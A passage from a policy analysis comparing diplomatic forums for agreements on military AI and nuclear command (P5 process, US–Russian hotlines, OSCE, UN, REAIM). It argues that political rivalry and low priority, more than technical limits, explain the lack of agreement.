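| Dialogue promised in Shenzhen | United States and Russia, with China | Agreement among the three | Set up crisis contacts |
| OSCE | All four, with 53 other states | Consensus | Exchange information on conventional forces |
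| UN General Assembly | All four | Majority vote, not binding | Keep up pressure and ask for reports |
| Talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons | All four | Consensus | Set rules for conventional autonomous weapons |
| REAIM summits | Britain and France in 2026; the United States also in 2024 | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Share good practice among willing states |

The P5 process began in London in 2009, when Britain invited the other nuclear-weapon states to discuss confidence-building. Its members take turns coordinating it, and it has no secretariat. It has a great advantage for talks on AI because it already includes China, as Washington wants, and Britain and France, as Moscow wants. It also meets Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states discuss these subjects mainly among themselves, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are absent.

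The P5 process has had modest results. The five nuclear-weapon states published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015 and a joint statement on nuclear war in 2022, and since the invasion of Ukraine they have mostly met at a lower level. Any one of them can block a text, so the process would be a poor place to negotiate limits, particularly if the other four had to wait for a Russian or Chinese diplomat to get new instructions.

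Russia objects that governments have no common definition of human control. The five have already written a glossary together, so adding entries for "human in the loop", "decision support" and "critical action" should be manageable, and it would not commit them to do anything. If Russia refused even that, its complaint about missing definitions would be much harder to take seriously.

The links between Washington and Moscow are better for practical work. Two governments can agree faster than five, and these two already have the equipment for sending messages. But this route leaves out Britain, France and China, any of which might own the AI agent in question. London and Paris could partly solve this, without waiting for the Americans, by adding the same message to the accident agreements they made with Moscow in the 1970s.

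The OSCE has the right membership for the region and is the only forum in the table devoted to European security. But it works by consensus, China is not a member, and it is too large for talks about nuclear command systems. Because Russia no longer sends data under the Vienna Document, the OSCE is best suited to exchanges about conventional forces among states willing to take part.

Supporters of the UN route can point out that the four nuclear powers can't block a text in the General Assembly. They can't block one at a REAIM summit either, but the Assembly includes all four. Resolution 80/23 passed over their objections and put the subject back on the agenda a year later. Governments that oppose it have to explain themselves in public, which is how Russia's reasons became known. However, the Assembly can't make them comply, and repeated defeats may lead them to ignore it. The treaty banning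 nuclear weapons is an extreme case, where the members can agree on a great deal because no nuclear-armed state takes part.

UN talks that need consensus give every government in a large membership a veto, which makes them about the hardest setting in which to regulate a weapon that major powers want. At a conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise of further talks over two years and no commitment to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

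The two most useful routes are therefore the US–Russian links, for sending messages, and the P5, for definitions. They would not compete, and neither needs the UN's approval. The General Assembly is most useful for asking each year whether governments have done any of this.

### Politics, technology or lack of interest?

Technology is probably not the main obstacle, because governments have not consistently agreed even on measures that need no verification. All four powers voted against Resolution 80/23, which required no inspections.

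The American and Russian responses to research on verification also suggest that fear of cheating is not the only obstacle to an agreement. In 2025, Brazil and Norway proposed a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. The United States opposed it because of the cost. Russia said it made no sense to design methods before negotiating an agreement, and that it would renegotiate from scratch anything the group produced without Russian experts. Russia's argument about timing has some merit, since inspectors need to know what they are supposed to check. But governments that were eager for an agreement and worried only about cheating would have had good reason to pay for the research.

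Technical limits make some treaties impractical. Even friendly governments, for example, would struggle to verify a ban on high-risk AI models inside each other's command networks. But those limits don't explain why the governments have not held a hotline rehearsal.

Political rivalry explains the lack of agreement better than technical problems do. The Observer Research Foundation attributes the limits of resolution 80/23 to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Governments' positions have also changed with politics, while the technical problems have stayed much the same. The United States endorsed the REAIM text under Biden and refused the next one under Trump. Russia turned down talks because of Ukraine. The United States and China announced their incident channel after a summit between their leaders.

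Still, rivalry was at least as intense during much of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on hotlines, accident notices and rules for warships. Rivalry also cannot explain why Britain and France, which are allies of the United States and agree with it about human control, have not joined it in publishing a common list of the actions they consider critical.

A simpler explanation is that leaders do not yet care enough. They agreed to the Moscow–Washington hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had threatened them personally, and to the naval rules after losing ships in years of collisions. No government has reported a nuclear alert caused by modern AI, so officials can always find something more urgent to do. The US–China channel fits this pattern to some extent, because the two governments announced it less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, though the timing doesn't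 prove that the breach led to the channel.

A government may also lack interest in an agreement because it sees an advantage in staying free to act. The talks on autonomous weapons are useful evidence because they don't involve the secrets of nuclear command. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules there too. Advocacy groups accused Russia in particular of obstruction, and said that the leading developers wanted fewer restrictions. Russia promoted a treaty on state conduct in cyberspace at the same UN session in October 2026, so it doesn't oppose all binding agreements. Its support appears to depend on whether it drafted the rules.

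The governments probably have no treaty mainly because they are rivals, and have not taken small practical steps mainly because they give them low priority. Rivalry contributes to the low priority, since a minister who expects little from Moscow won't spend much time on a proposal to it. But low priority is easier to fix than rivalry. A president would need only a morning to order a rehearsal of incident messages, and the Russian side would only need to answer.

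The dialogue promised in Shenzhen will test this judgement. If the three governments meet, get along reasonably well and still leave AI off the agenda, it will be difficult to keep blaming the war in Ukraine for the lack of agreement.
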